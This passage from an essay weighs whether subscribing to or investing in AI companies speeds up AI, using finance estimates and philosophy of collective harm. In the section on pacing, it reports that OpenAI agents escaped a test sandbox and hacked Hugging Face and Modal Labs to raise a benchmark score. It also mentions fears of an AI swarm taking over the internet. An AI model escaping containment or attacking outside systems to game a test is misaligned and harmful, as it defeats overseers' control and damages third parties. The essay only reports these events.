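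To find out how far below the limit the real effect lies, the commenter considered three ways in which Microsoft might gain from a higher price: selling shares, paying for things with shares, and borrowing. The first two ran into a problem. Microsoft had been buying back more shares than it issued for several years, and a company that is buying shares prefers them cheap. By this route, selling Microsoft stock would help Microsoft. The commenter set both effects to zero and estimated only the effect on borrowing:

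1. Microsoft pays 2% interest, and would pay 4% if its share price fell by $200. Each cent off the price therefore adds 0.0001 percentage points.
2. On $60 billion of debt, a price one cent lower for a year costs Microsoft $60,000.
3. Selling $300,000 of shares lowers the price by one cent for one month, which costs $5,000.
4. A tenth of Microsoft's spending goes on AI, so the sale cuts AI spending by $500.

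The commenter called the model "incredibly crude" and thought that both figures in the third step were too high. The price effect was certainly too high. Microsoft has about 7.4 billion shares, so a one-cent fall in the share price takes $74 million off its market value. With a multiplier of 1, a $300,000 sale takes off only $300,000, or about 0.004 cents a share. But the effect may last longer than a month. If it lasts two years, Microsoft pays about $490 more in interest.

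The assumption that a tenth of the money goes to AI may also be too low. A reply pointed out that Microsoft might spend most of an extra dollar on AI even if it spends little of its average dollar on it. The corrected estimate is between $49 and $490, depending on the fraction that goes to AI. The commenter's figure of $500 is near the top of that range, though the commenter reached it through errors that partly cancel out.

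According to the same reply, buybacks may not matter, because if Microsoft sold someone $1 of shares during a buyback, it would still end up with $1 more than otherwise. That is true when someone buys shares from Microsoft. But a person selling $300,000 of shares on the exchange affects Microsoft only through the share price, and a company buying its own shares gains when the price falls.

The Microsoft estimate shouldn't be applied to companies that are selling shares, because Microsoft was buying back its own when the commenter wrote. Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet were all raising money from shares in 2026. If a company is about to issue new shares equal to 5% of the existing ones, and the multiplier is 1, an investor who sells $300,000 of its shares on the exchange reduces the amount it raises by $15,000. That is 30 times the Microsoft estimate, although only part of the $15,000 would have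 been spent on AI.

### Whether large technology companies need outside money

Another argument in the same discussion was that Google is probably already spending as much on AI as it usefully can, and that it is limited more by a shortage of talent and good research ideas than by a shortage of cash. If so, its share price and borrowing costs make no difference to AI development.

The borrowing of 2026 makes this harder to believe. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had issued about $194 billion of bonds by July 7, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026). Alphabet raised close to $60 billion in about four months, selling bonds in currencies from the Swiss franc to the yen, according to Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo*. That was four times what it had sold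 in its first 26 years. In February it sold a 100-year bond, according to Zawya's *Tech companies tap debt markets to fund AI and cloud expansion* (2026).

But companies can borrow even when they don't need to. Goldman Sachs expected the five largest data-centre operators (those four and Microsoft) to make about $750 billion of capital investments in 2026 and to bring in about $778 billion from their operations. Together, they could have paid for those investments without borrowing and had about $28 billion left for dividends, buybacks and repaying debt. If borrowing had become more expensive, some of them might have cut their buybacks and kept building.

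The five companies would find it harder to pay for their capital spending without investors in 2027. Goldman expected them to issue $400 billion of bonds that year, about 35% of their capital spending, which implies spending of more than $1.1 trillion. To pay for that themselves, they would need nearly 50% more cash from their operations than in 2026. Some companies also need investors' money more than others. Oracle already needed it in March 2026, when it had $131 billion of debt and $38 billion of cash, and planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion from bonds and shares during the year.

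The return that investors ask for has risen too little so far to slow these companies down much. On bonds of five to seven years, four of them paid 0.5 percentage points above the risk-free rate in 2025 and 0.6 in 2026. On $250 billion of borrowing, that increase costs $250 million a year, or about 0.03% of their capital spending.

A shortage of willing lenders may become a bigger problem. In February, investors placed orders for nearly five times as many of these companies' bonds as were on sale. By July, they were ordering less than twice as many. Bankers told Bloomberg that the companies had to borrow abroad because they couldn't raise that much in America alone without sharply increasing their costs. So the claim that these companies don't need outside money was roughly right a few years ago, is doubtful for 2026, and will probably be wrong by 2027 if they build as much as Goldman expects.

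### Private rounds and bonds

An investor in a private funding round pays the company directly, so she can help fund it without moving the share price. These rounds are usually open only to institutions and wealthy people. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic privately sold $26 billion of stock at $83 a share to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Investors are replaceable too, and this probably matters more now than it used to. A million dollars was 0.8% of Anthropic's first round in 2021 and about 0.0015% of its round in May 2026. If someone declined to invest in 2021, the founders may have needed some effort to replace the money, but by 2026 other investors would have supplied it at once.

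An ordinary saver is more likely to supply new money through bonds than through shares. A company never has to repay its shareholders, but it has to repay a bond on a set date. It often does so by selling another bond, so it has to keep persuading lenders. Khomyn reports in CNA that the five largest data-centre operators issued 11% of new American investment-grade bonds (those with low credit risk) in 2026, up from 2% in 2024. If the teacher's retirement plan puts $100 into a typical mix of such bonds as companies issue them, about $11 goes directly to those five.

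Some of that $11 will have nothing to do with AI. When investors order far more bonds than a company is selling, such as five dollars of orders for every dollar of bonds, another lender would have provided the money anyway. As orders fall towards one dollar for every dollar of bonds, a lender who stays away is more likely to leave the company short or force it to offer lenders better terms.

### Index funds

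The teacher's $50,000 in an S&P 500 fund has no new effect on share prices while she holds it, though selling it would affect them. Her exposure to AI can still grow without any decision by her, because the fund holds companies in proportion to their market value. When AI shares rise faster than others, they become a larger part of the fund. According to Khomyn, six companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, produced 57% of the index's gains between April and the autumn of 2026.

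New contributions do affect prices. Suppose the teacher moves $100 from bonds into the fund. At Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier of 5, she adds $500 to the value of the stock market, of which about 44%, or $220, belongs to companies that depend on AI. If those companies sell new shares equal to 1% of their existing ones while the effect lasts, they raise $2.20 more than they otherwise would. At a multiplier of 1.5, the low end of the American dividend study, the extra amount is 66 cents. Only some of that would pay for AI development, since many of these companies don't develop AI.

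Index funds also make prices more sensitive to everyone else's trades. A manager who picks shares may sell Nvidia when she thinks it costs too much, which holds the price down. An index fund keeps its shares whatever the price, so other investors who want to buy have to bid higher to find a seller. By leaving her money in the fund, the teacher slightly increases the effect on prices of investors who choose to buy or sell AI shares.

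If she moved her savings into bonds to avoid speeding up AI, she might give AI companies more money directly. On the figures above, $100 in her share fund raises at most a few dollars for them, while $11 of every $100 of newly issued investment-grade bonds goes to the largest data-centre operators. This comparison overstates the effect of buying bonds, because it ignores the other lenders who would buy them if she didn't. She could avoid funding AI companies directly by buying government bonds or a fund that holds neither their shares nor their bonds.

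## Whether speeding up AI is a harm, and whether it matters which company is paid

Suppose the teacher's subscription and savings make advanced AI arrive sooner, if only by a fraction of a second. That counts against her only if its arriving sooner is worse. If acceleration does more good than harm, she has contributed to something good and has nothing to make up for. She might still deserve some criticism for doing what she believed was wrong, just as the waiter deserved some on nights when the drain didn't block.

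Speeding up AI can be bad even if AI is good. Someone might expect AI to cure diseases and end poverty, and still think those outcomes would be more likely if AI came two years later.

### Less time to prepare

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

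The letter's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down, rather than a pause, and they disagree about much else, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. So the letter shows that many people who build AI think its speed could become dangerous, but not that they all thought it was already moving too fast.

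By September, Dario Amodei thought AI development should slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

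Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two of research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

Lawmakers need time too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws said that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said society may need time "to harden around some of these new capability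 levels".

However, if safety researchers learn mainly from advanced models, bringing those models forward also brings the research forward. Researchers then need a long interval between the first models worth studying and the first that could cause a catastrophe. A single push that brought every model forward by a day would not change that interval, though lawmakers and the public would have a day less to prepare. Money that keeps increasing the speed of progress, as continuing subscriptions might, shortens the interval.

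People who favour slowing down also disagree about how much time is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says making the risk very small would take many years. If he is right and the world gets only two years, one day more or less may hardly matter. It would matter more if two years were nearly enough.

### The cost of waiting

If AI will save lives, delaying it also means that more people die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about existential risk, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

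His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI-designed medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Let x be the probability that launching kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true whenever x is below about 97%. The limit is that high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

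The teacher's money affects when AI arrives, so Bostrom's model of timing is more relevant. In that model, safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it a year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But on Bostrom's assumptions 2.5% of people die during that year, and a launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, which makes the cost of waiting about 2% as well. His formula gives these best waiting times:

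| Risk if launched now | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The death rate in this calculation is too high for the next few years. Bostrom gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive now will die decades from now, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With a realistic death rate, the best wait at a 20% risk and 10% progress is several years instead of eight months.

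In more elaborate versions, Bostrom assumes that safety researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before using the system widely. In many of his scenarios, the best launch date is earlier than the default, so speeding up AI would be a benefit. The old, the sick and the poor would gain most, because they have the least to lose and can't wait as long.

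But Bostrom's plan requires somebody to be able to pause at the end. He suggests that a company well ahead of its competitors could use its lead to take precautions, but close competition leaves less time for this, and leads are currently a few months at most. So on his own assumptions, a subscription that helps a runner-up catch the leader may do harm, even if it also brings the benefits of AI sooner.

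He also lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Most of them, such as new bureaucracy or a ban that never ends, have little to do with one person cancelling a chatbot subscription. But one may apply to consumers, because customers in democratic countries who withhold their money slow the companies they would otherwise pay and not the ones in China. Amodei gives the same reason, among others, for refusing to stop altogether.

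The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's position abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. If future generations matter too, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now living, and a few years' delay does comparatively little harm. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays could be worthwhile. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of extinction in return for a very long life. He thinks AI companies should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take that risk.

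In an online discussion, also entitled *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says that he doesn't endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible, complex view. His paper is therefore a weaker defence of acceleration than it would seem from its numbers.

Counting future generations doesn't settle whether speeding up AI is a harm, though, because people remain exposed to other existential risks while they wait for safer AI. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed those risks against the risk from AI and was surprised how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could be rational for humanity.

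Others doubt that the risk is large. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of the 2023 call for a pause argued that it focused on hypothetical threats and ignored present misuse, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. If they are right, the teacher has less reason to fear extinction, but she may still object to what AI companies are doing now. In an essay that Haggstrom criticises, Amodei himself dismissed some predictions of disaster as too theoretical, but he became more worried after a real attack, the one on Hugging Face.

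### Acting on a 60% belief

Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 60% chance that speeding up AI is harmful and a 40% chance that it is beneficial. She should not necessarily oppose it, because the possible benefit may be much larger than the possible harm.

Take one day of acceleration for the whole field. If acceleration is beneficial, suppose it saves 100,000 of the 170,000 people who would have died that day. If it is harmful, suppose that each year of acceleration adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, after allowing for any benefits. One day then adds 1/365 of a point, which for 8 billion people is an expected loss of about 219,000 lives:

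0.4 × 100,000 − 0.6 × 219,000 = about −91,000

On these figures she should oppose acceleration. But if a year of acceleration adds only 0.2 percentage points, the expected loss on the harmful side is about 44,000 lives, and the net result is a gain of roughly 14,000. She should then welcome acceleration, even though she still thinks it is more likely to be harmful than beneficial. The break-even point is about 0.3 percentage points a year, and nobody knows the true figure well enough to say whether it is above or below that.

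If she also counts future people, and extinction is therefore ten times as bad, the break-even point falls to 0.03. This calculation is harder to trust. She may doubt whether people who don't yet exist count at all, and there is no obvious way to compare what is at stake on a view where they count with what is at stake on a view where they don't. If she adds up the lives, the view with the biggest numbers determines the result even when she thinks that view is unlikely.

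One alternative is the "moral parliament" mentioned in the reply that appears to be Bostrom's. The teacher imagines an assembly in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain. A view can't dominate merely because the stakes would be enormous if it were right. For example, the delegates who favour acceleration might get her support for AI in medical research and give way on her chatbot.

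### The case for paying a more careful company

Some people who worry about AI keep paying for it but choose whom to pay, like the users who moved from ChatGPT to Claude in 2026. Their reasoning usually goes like this:

1. Their money helps a more careful company gain customers and investment.
2. Its success shows rivals that caution pays, and they copy its practices.
3. As a leading company, it has more influence on the law.
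4. The reduction in risk outweighs any speed that the money adds.

Amodei makes a similar argument for Anthropic's existence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they have to compete with it for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

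The main reply is that a strong competitor makes everyone go faster, whatever its intentions. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that this influence works better for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals may copy Anthropic's safety practices, but they also respond to its products by hurrying their own. Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever the others do, though all might prefer that everyone slowed down. Even a careful company in that position may keep racing when it knows it should slow down.

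Michael Dickens, who pays for Claude and published an estimate of how much a subscriber should donate to offset the harm, wrote that Anthropic might be the least unsafe AI company, in which case speeding it up would improve everyone's chances. He expects that speeding it up is bad, though he isn't confident about it. He also dropped an argument from his first draft that paying AI companies might be good because they spend some of the money on safety research. He saw no strong reason to think that more revenue would raise the total spent on that research.

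### Jaan Tallinn's investment

Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, according to the EA Forum. Because he thought AI was a threat, he put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including DeepMind, hoping to steer the technology towards safety. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*.

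This works only if another investor would have put in the same sum. In that case, Tallinn's money didn't speed Anthropic up, but it meant the founders had to listen to him instead of someone less worried. Otherwise, he displaced no one and paid for faster AI. In 2021, his money may have partly replaced another investor's and partly sped Anthropic up.

By April 2023, Tallinn believed that his plan had failed. He complained of a gap between private concern about AI and public reluctance to do anything about it. He later told critics on a forum that they were wrong to imply that AI would arrive much more slowly without his investments. But he accepted that their criticism was fair if investors ought to choose as though deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. If all the worried investors had stayed away in 2021, Anthropic might have found them much harder to replace than Tallinn alone.

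The teacher would find it harder to use Tallinn's reasons to defend buying ten shares. She would almost certainly displace another buyer, since investors ordered far more shares than were on sale, but she would gain almost no influence. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a special share, and an independent trust appoints most of the board, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*.

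### What the companies did in 2026

Rivals sometimes copy a safety promise. On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. The Indian Express reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct. The White House later recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

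It is less clear that Anthropic's example was the reason. Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing the pace of AI for weeks. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable model for a little more than two weeks before Amodei's essay appeared, after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. This accident may have done more to slow OpenAI down than Anthropic's example did. Staff can also put pressure on a company, as hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees did when they signed a letter calling for limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

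Anthropic has also taken steps to slow down. It agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research, and it delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. They estimate that the six-week delay would add two or three days, though they think that estimate is slightly too low. Both are much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

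Other evidence makes Anthropic look less different from its rivals. Amodei admits that Anthropic's models have been involved in incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe. In August the company raised its rating of the risk of its models going out of control from "very low" to "low". According to The Straits Times, the company warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if AI takes over much of AI research, while seeking about $100 billion to keep building AI. The warning is honest, but it doesn't slow AI development. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers suspected Amodei's September essay was marketing for the share sale.

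The companies have had less success with governments. President Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook", Alberto writes. In November Amodei suggested a law that would let the government block dangerous models and limit how quickly companies use new models to build the next ones. Even if Congress passes such a law, it will be hard to tell how much Anthropic's market share contributed.

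### Switching companies and starting to pay

Someone who moves her money from one AI company to another needs less of the argument for supporting a careful company than someone who brings new money to the industry. If the teacher cancels ChatGPT and pays Anthropic the same $20, the two companies together receive the same amount as before. To defend the switch, she only has to believe that Anthropic will do less harm with the money than OpenAI would. A colleague who has never paid for a chatbot and now subscribes to Claude adds $20 to the industry. She has to believe that Anthropic's good influence outweighs the speed her money adds, and one copied promise and a few weeks of delay are weak evidence for that. An investor who buys new shares with money that would otherwise have gone into government bonds has to believe the same thing.

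Even switching from OpenAI to Anthropic could speed up the race. If OpenAI were well ahead, the money moved to Anthropic would help close the gap and leave OpenAI less room to slow down. If Anthropic were ahead, the money would lengthen its lead, which would help only if Anthropic used the lead for safety. The same reasoning would apply to Google or any other company that turned out to be more careful, so a customer who pays a company because it is careful has to keep checking that it is.

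## Whether one buyer or investor makes a difference

The estimate for a steady Claude subscriber is that each $20 payment brings Anthropic's next model forward by about a fiftieth of a second. That figure is an average, and the teacher could fairly object that companies don't plan in units of $20. Anthropic won't order one chip fewer because she cancels. If so, cancelling has no effect on when the model arrives and can't reduce any harm that acceleration does.

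This is the inefficacy objection. Philosophers have mostly discussed it with chickens and cars, but it applies to chatbots too:

1. The harm that everyone's payments do together gives the teacher a reason to stop paying only if there would be less harm without her payment.
2. There would be just as much harm without her payment.
3. So the harm gives her no reason to stop paying.

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong came to a similar conclusion about driving. According to Nefsky's *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), he thinks it isn't wrong to take a gas-guzzling SUV out on a particular sunny Sunday afternoon. Nefsky points out that if one drive changes nothing, it's hard to see why the driver has any moral reason to stay at home, let alone a duty to.

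Dividing the harm among everyone who pays doesn't answer the objection, because a person's share of the total doesn't show what would have happened without her. By this method, the teacher, who supplied six billionths of OpenAI's quarterly revenue, would have done six billionths of the harm. Derek Parfit criticised this way of counting in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) gives an example of the kind Parfit used. Five people together save 25 lives, though four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person seems to do better by joining the group than by saving one stranger who will otherwise die. But the other four would save all 25 without her, so if she joins them, the stranger dies and no one extra is saved.

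### Kagan's threshold argument

Kagan rejects premise 2, that there would be just as much harm without her. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing. But each has a 1-in-25 chance of leading to an order for 25 more chickens, so on average it leads to one more chicken. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a bigger crate makes the chance of triggering an order smaller and the order larger by the same factor.

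The same calculation works for computing power. Suppose an AI company orders another $1 billion block for each extra $1 billion of yearly revenue. The teacher pays $240 a year:

Chance of triggering an order = $240 ÷ $1 billion = about 1 in 4.2 million

Expected effect = ($240 ÷ $1 billion) × $1 billion = $240 of computing power

A real company spends only part of its revenue on computing power for development, about 37 cents of each subscription dollar on the earlier estimate. An extra $1 billion of revenue would then lead to an order of about $365 million, and the teacher's expected effect would be about $88 a year. That equals twelve months at the average of $7.30, so large, occasional orders don't by themselves make her expected effect smaller.

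Whether her subscription makes a difference depends on the company's total revenue for the year, not on whether hers is the payment that takes it past the threshold. If the company ends the year with $67.4 billion, no single subscriber made a difference, because revenue would have passed $67 billion without that person's payment. But if it ends the year with $67 billion and $100, each of the millions of subscribers who paid $240 made a difference to the order, because revenue would have fallen short without that person's payment.

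Kagan allows an exception for buyers with special information. If the teacher somehow knew that revenue would be $67.4 billion whether or not she paid, and that the next order required $68 billion, her payment would have no chance of triggering that order. On this view, it would do no expected harm, at least through that order.

### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that real buyers are often close to Kagan's exception. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest cheaply and burns them in his stove. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. Anyone who knows his sales history knows that he is extremely unlikely to cross that threshold by exactly one sale, so one more purchase has almost no expected effect on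 how many T-shirts he prints.

Budolfson thinks the same is true of meat and electricity. Wholesalers and supermarkets regularly have some meat left over, and this slack absorbs the effect of one customer buying less. When someone turns off her lights, the change is lost to rounding when the power company adds up its meter readings.

How much this matters for AI depends on how well anyone can predict a company's revenue. Suppose again that the company orders a $1 billion block at each whole billion, and that the best forecast of its revenue is $67.5 billion, as far from a threshold as possible. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, the teacher's $240 has these effects:

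| Typical forecasting error (standard deviation) | Chance of triggering an order | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 140 billion | Less than 1 cent |
| $250 million | 1 in 9.6 million | $104 |
| $500 million | 1 in 4.2 million | $237 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 4.2 million | $240 |

Budolfson is right about the top row and Kagan about the bottom two. AI companies look much more like the cases in the bottom rows. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, and probably nobody predicted it to within $500 million. The teacher also doesn't know where the thresholds are, which adds to her uncertainty.

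The larger a company's orders, the more uncertain its future revenue must be for the average effect to be a good guide to one buyer's effect. If the company signs contracts in blocks of $100 billion, the typical error in its revenue forecast has to be at least about $50 billion. That would be a huge error in a forecast for next year, but not in one for 2029, and the largest contracts depend on revenue years ahead.

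### Answers to Budolfson

The main reply to Budolfson is *Counting Your Chickens*, by Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022). It uses data about chicken production to show that a large number of purchases has a non-negligible expected effect, and works back from there to the expected effect of one. In the AI case, suppose that Anthropic would spend $88 million less on development if a million subscribers left. If they left one at a time, the effects would have to add up to $88 million, so on average each would be $88. Some may be close to zero, but then others must be larger than $88. The teacher can treat the effect of her leaving as close to zero only if she has reason to think that it differs from the rest. Usually she has none, although Isaacs and colleagues accept that some purchases have negligible expected effects.

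A buffer doesn't much change whether one buyer makes a difference. *Two inadequate arguments against moral vegetarianism* describes a supermarket that expects to sell about 100 steaks a day and stocks 110 to be safe. The supermarket will still cut its order if enough steaks go unsold, and the extra ten only change how many that takes. Anthropic's cash reserve similarly lets the company ignore a bad month, but not a customer base that keeps shrinking.

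McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, also argue that individual shoppers have a real economic effect. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* judges such arguments unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. But an effect is easier to show for AI than for meat. A shopper pays a supermarket, several steps away from the farm, and Budolfson doubts that one purchase changes a farm's revenue at all. The teacher pays the developer directly, which raises its revenue by $20 unless another customer was waiting to take her place.

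Budolfson has another argument that fits AI better. Many American ranchers graze their cattle on government land, and the number of permits limits how many animals they can keep. A slightly higher price for beef doesn't create more permits. A shortage of chips can limit AI companies in the same way for a year or two. This argument doesn't depend on the teacher's payment being small, because even a million new subscribers couldn't quickly increase the supply of chips. Over a longer period the comparison fails, because higher prices give chipmakers a reason to build more factories.

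Basing the case against buying on expected effects also has an odd consequence, which Budolfson describes for farms. Suppose factory farmers deliberately bred far more animals than they could sell, so that no customer could affect the number bred. Buying their meat would then do no expected harm, even though the farmers were behaving worse. Similarly, if an AI company spent recklessly whatever its customers did, they would not have to worry about affecting its spending.

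### Small, steady effects

Some AI spending can change by small amounts rather than in blocks. When Anthropic rents capacity at short notice, for example, it can rent slightly more or less. In such cases, the teacher almost certainly has a tiny effect, rather than a tiny chance of a large one. The expected number of dollars may be the same, but she can now ask whether an effect that small is bad for anyone.

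*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) discusses Parfit's best-known example of this problem. Ten thousand people in a desert are suffering from thirst. Another ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart, which will carry it to the thirsty people to share equally. Each pint added gives every thirsty person about one extra drop, which is too little for any of them to feel a difference.

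Kagan denies that every contribution in such a case could be imperceptible. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which supposedly raises the current too little for the victim to notice. The victim says he isn't in pain when all the switches are off, but says he is when they are all on. If no single switch changed his answer, he would still say he wasn't in pain at the end. Kagan concludes that at least one switch must make a difference the victim can feel, and that each person has some chance of controlling it.

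Kagan's argument can be applied to AI by dividing a year into about 1.6 billion steps, each a fiftieth of a second long. Suppose it would be worse for advanced AI to arrive a year sooner. If AI arriving one step sooner always left things exactly as good as before, then its arriving a whole year sooner would too. So at least one step must make things worse.

Nefsky doubts that there must be a sharp boundary of this kind, and Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, argues that some collective problems don't have one. Two outcomes can be on a par, meaning neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. If each small step leads to an outcome on a par with the last, no step makes things worse even though the whole series does. The philosopher Nye thinks we can still reason from expected consequences when there is no precise fact about whether an outcome is harmful.

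For existential risk, the teacher may not need to settle this dispute, because whether humanity survives is much less vague than whether someone is slightly less thirsty. If engineers repair a dangerous flaw an hour before a system would have escaped their control, the system might have escaped had it been released slightly earlier. Nobody can say which fraction of a second would matter, and Kagan's argument relies on that uncertainty.

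### Trades that other investors undo

Small investors can make the same excuse as small customers. In *Ethical AI investments?*, one commenter suggested that the person who had sold technology shares check whether the price changed between the first share sold and the last. If it didn't, the sale was probably too small to move the price by even a cent.

The threshold argument also applies here. On the earlier figures, a $300,000 sale lowers Microsoft's share price by about 0.004 cents on average. That average could come from a 1-in-247 chance of a one-cent fall, so the seller would usually see no change.

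But investors face a further problem, because other people's trades may offset theirs. If the teacher sells a share and the price dips, somebody who thinks it is now cheap may buy, whereas cancelling Claude doesn't usually prompt anybody else to subscribe. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that large investors might correct the price at once, so that a purchase only moves money to them. The commenter also asked where the line falls between tiny investors with no effect and big ones with all of it.

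There may be no such boundary. If other traders soon reverse 95% of the price change from a typical trade, the teacher's sale has 5% of the effect it would otherwise have had, and the same is true of a thousand sales like hers. The threshold argument shows only that small trades have, on average, a proportional share of whatever effect large trades have, which could be small.

In the earlier example of ten Anthropic shares, each dollar spent on existing shares raised at most 5 cents for the company, while a dollar of subscription pays for 37 cents of computing power. Premise 2 is therefore closer to the truth for someone who buys shares on the exchange than for a subscriber. The reason is unusual because, if other traders undid price changes completely, even a very large group of sellers would have no lasting effect through the price.

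### Minute chances of a vast harm

The teacher's effect is small in seconds and dollars, but it might not be small in lives. A year of payments brings Anthropic's next model forward by about a quarter of a second. Suppose the whole field gains a tenth of that, or 0.025 seconds, and that each year of acceleration adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so her subscription raises the risk by:

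0.01 × 0.025 ÷ 31.5 million = about 8 in a trillion

For 8 billion people, that is an expected loss of about 0.06 lives a year. If she also allows for a 40% chance that acceleration saves lives, using the earlier figures, the net loss falls to about 0.026 lives, or one life for every 38 people who subscribe for a year. That loss outweighs the benefit of easier lesson planning. But if a year of acceleration adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk, the result is one life saved for every 250 subscribers.

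Parfit warned against treating tiny risks as zero, and his warning applies to a chance of 8 in a trillion. In his example, if engineers ignored every one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophic fault, a nuclear reactor with many parts, running day after day, would not stay safe for long. The same is true of subscriptions. If 100 million people paid on the same terms as the teacher, the field would move about 29 days faster and the risk of extinction would rise by about 0.08 percentage points. If each of them ignored their own few trillionths, together they would ignore a risk of about 1 in 1,250.

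Ignoring chances below some cut-off also makes the answer depend on how she groups her choices. She might ignore the chance of making a difference if she considers each month's payments separately, but count it if she considers ten years of the same payments together.

Still, some people refuse to reason from tiny probabilities, and they have good reasons to be suspicious. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a trillion trillion lives with magic. Multiplying that number by even a very small chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify handing it over, and he can always promise more. Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God, has a similar structure. An 80,000 Hours interview covers a fundamental problem with the wager and whether to keep using expected value despite its problems. Hedden points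 out that expected value can't settle some threshold cases that involve infinities. If the teacher thinks the loss of humanity's future would be infinitely bad, then paying and cancelling both have an infinite expected loss, because either might somehow contribute to it, and she can't use expected value to decide which is worse.

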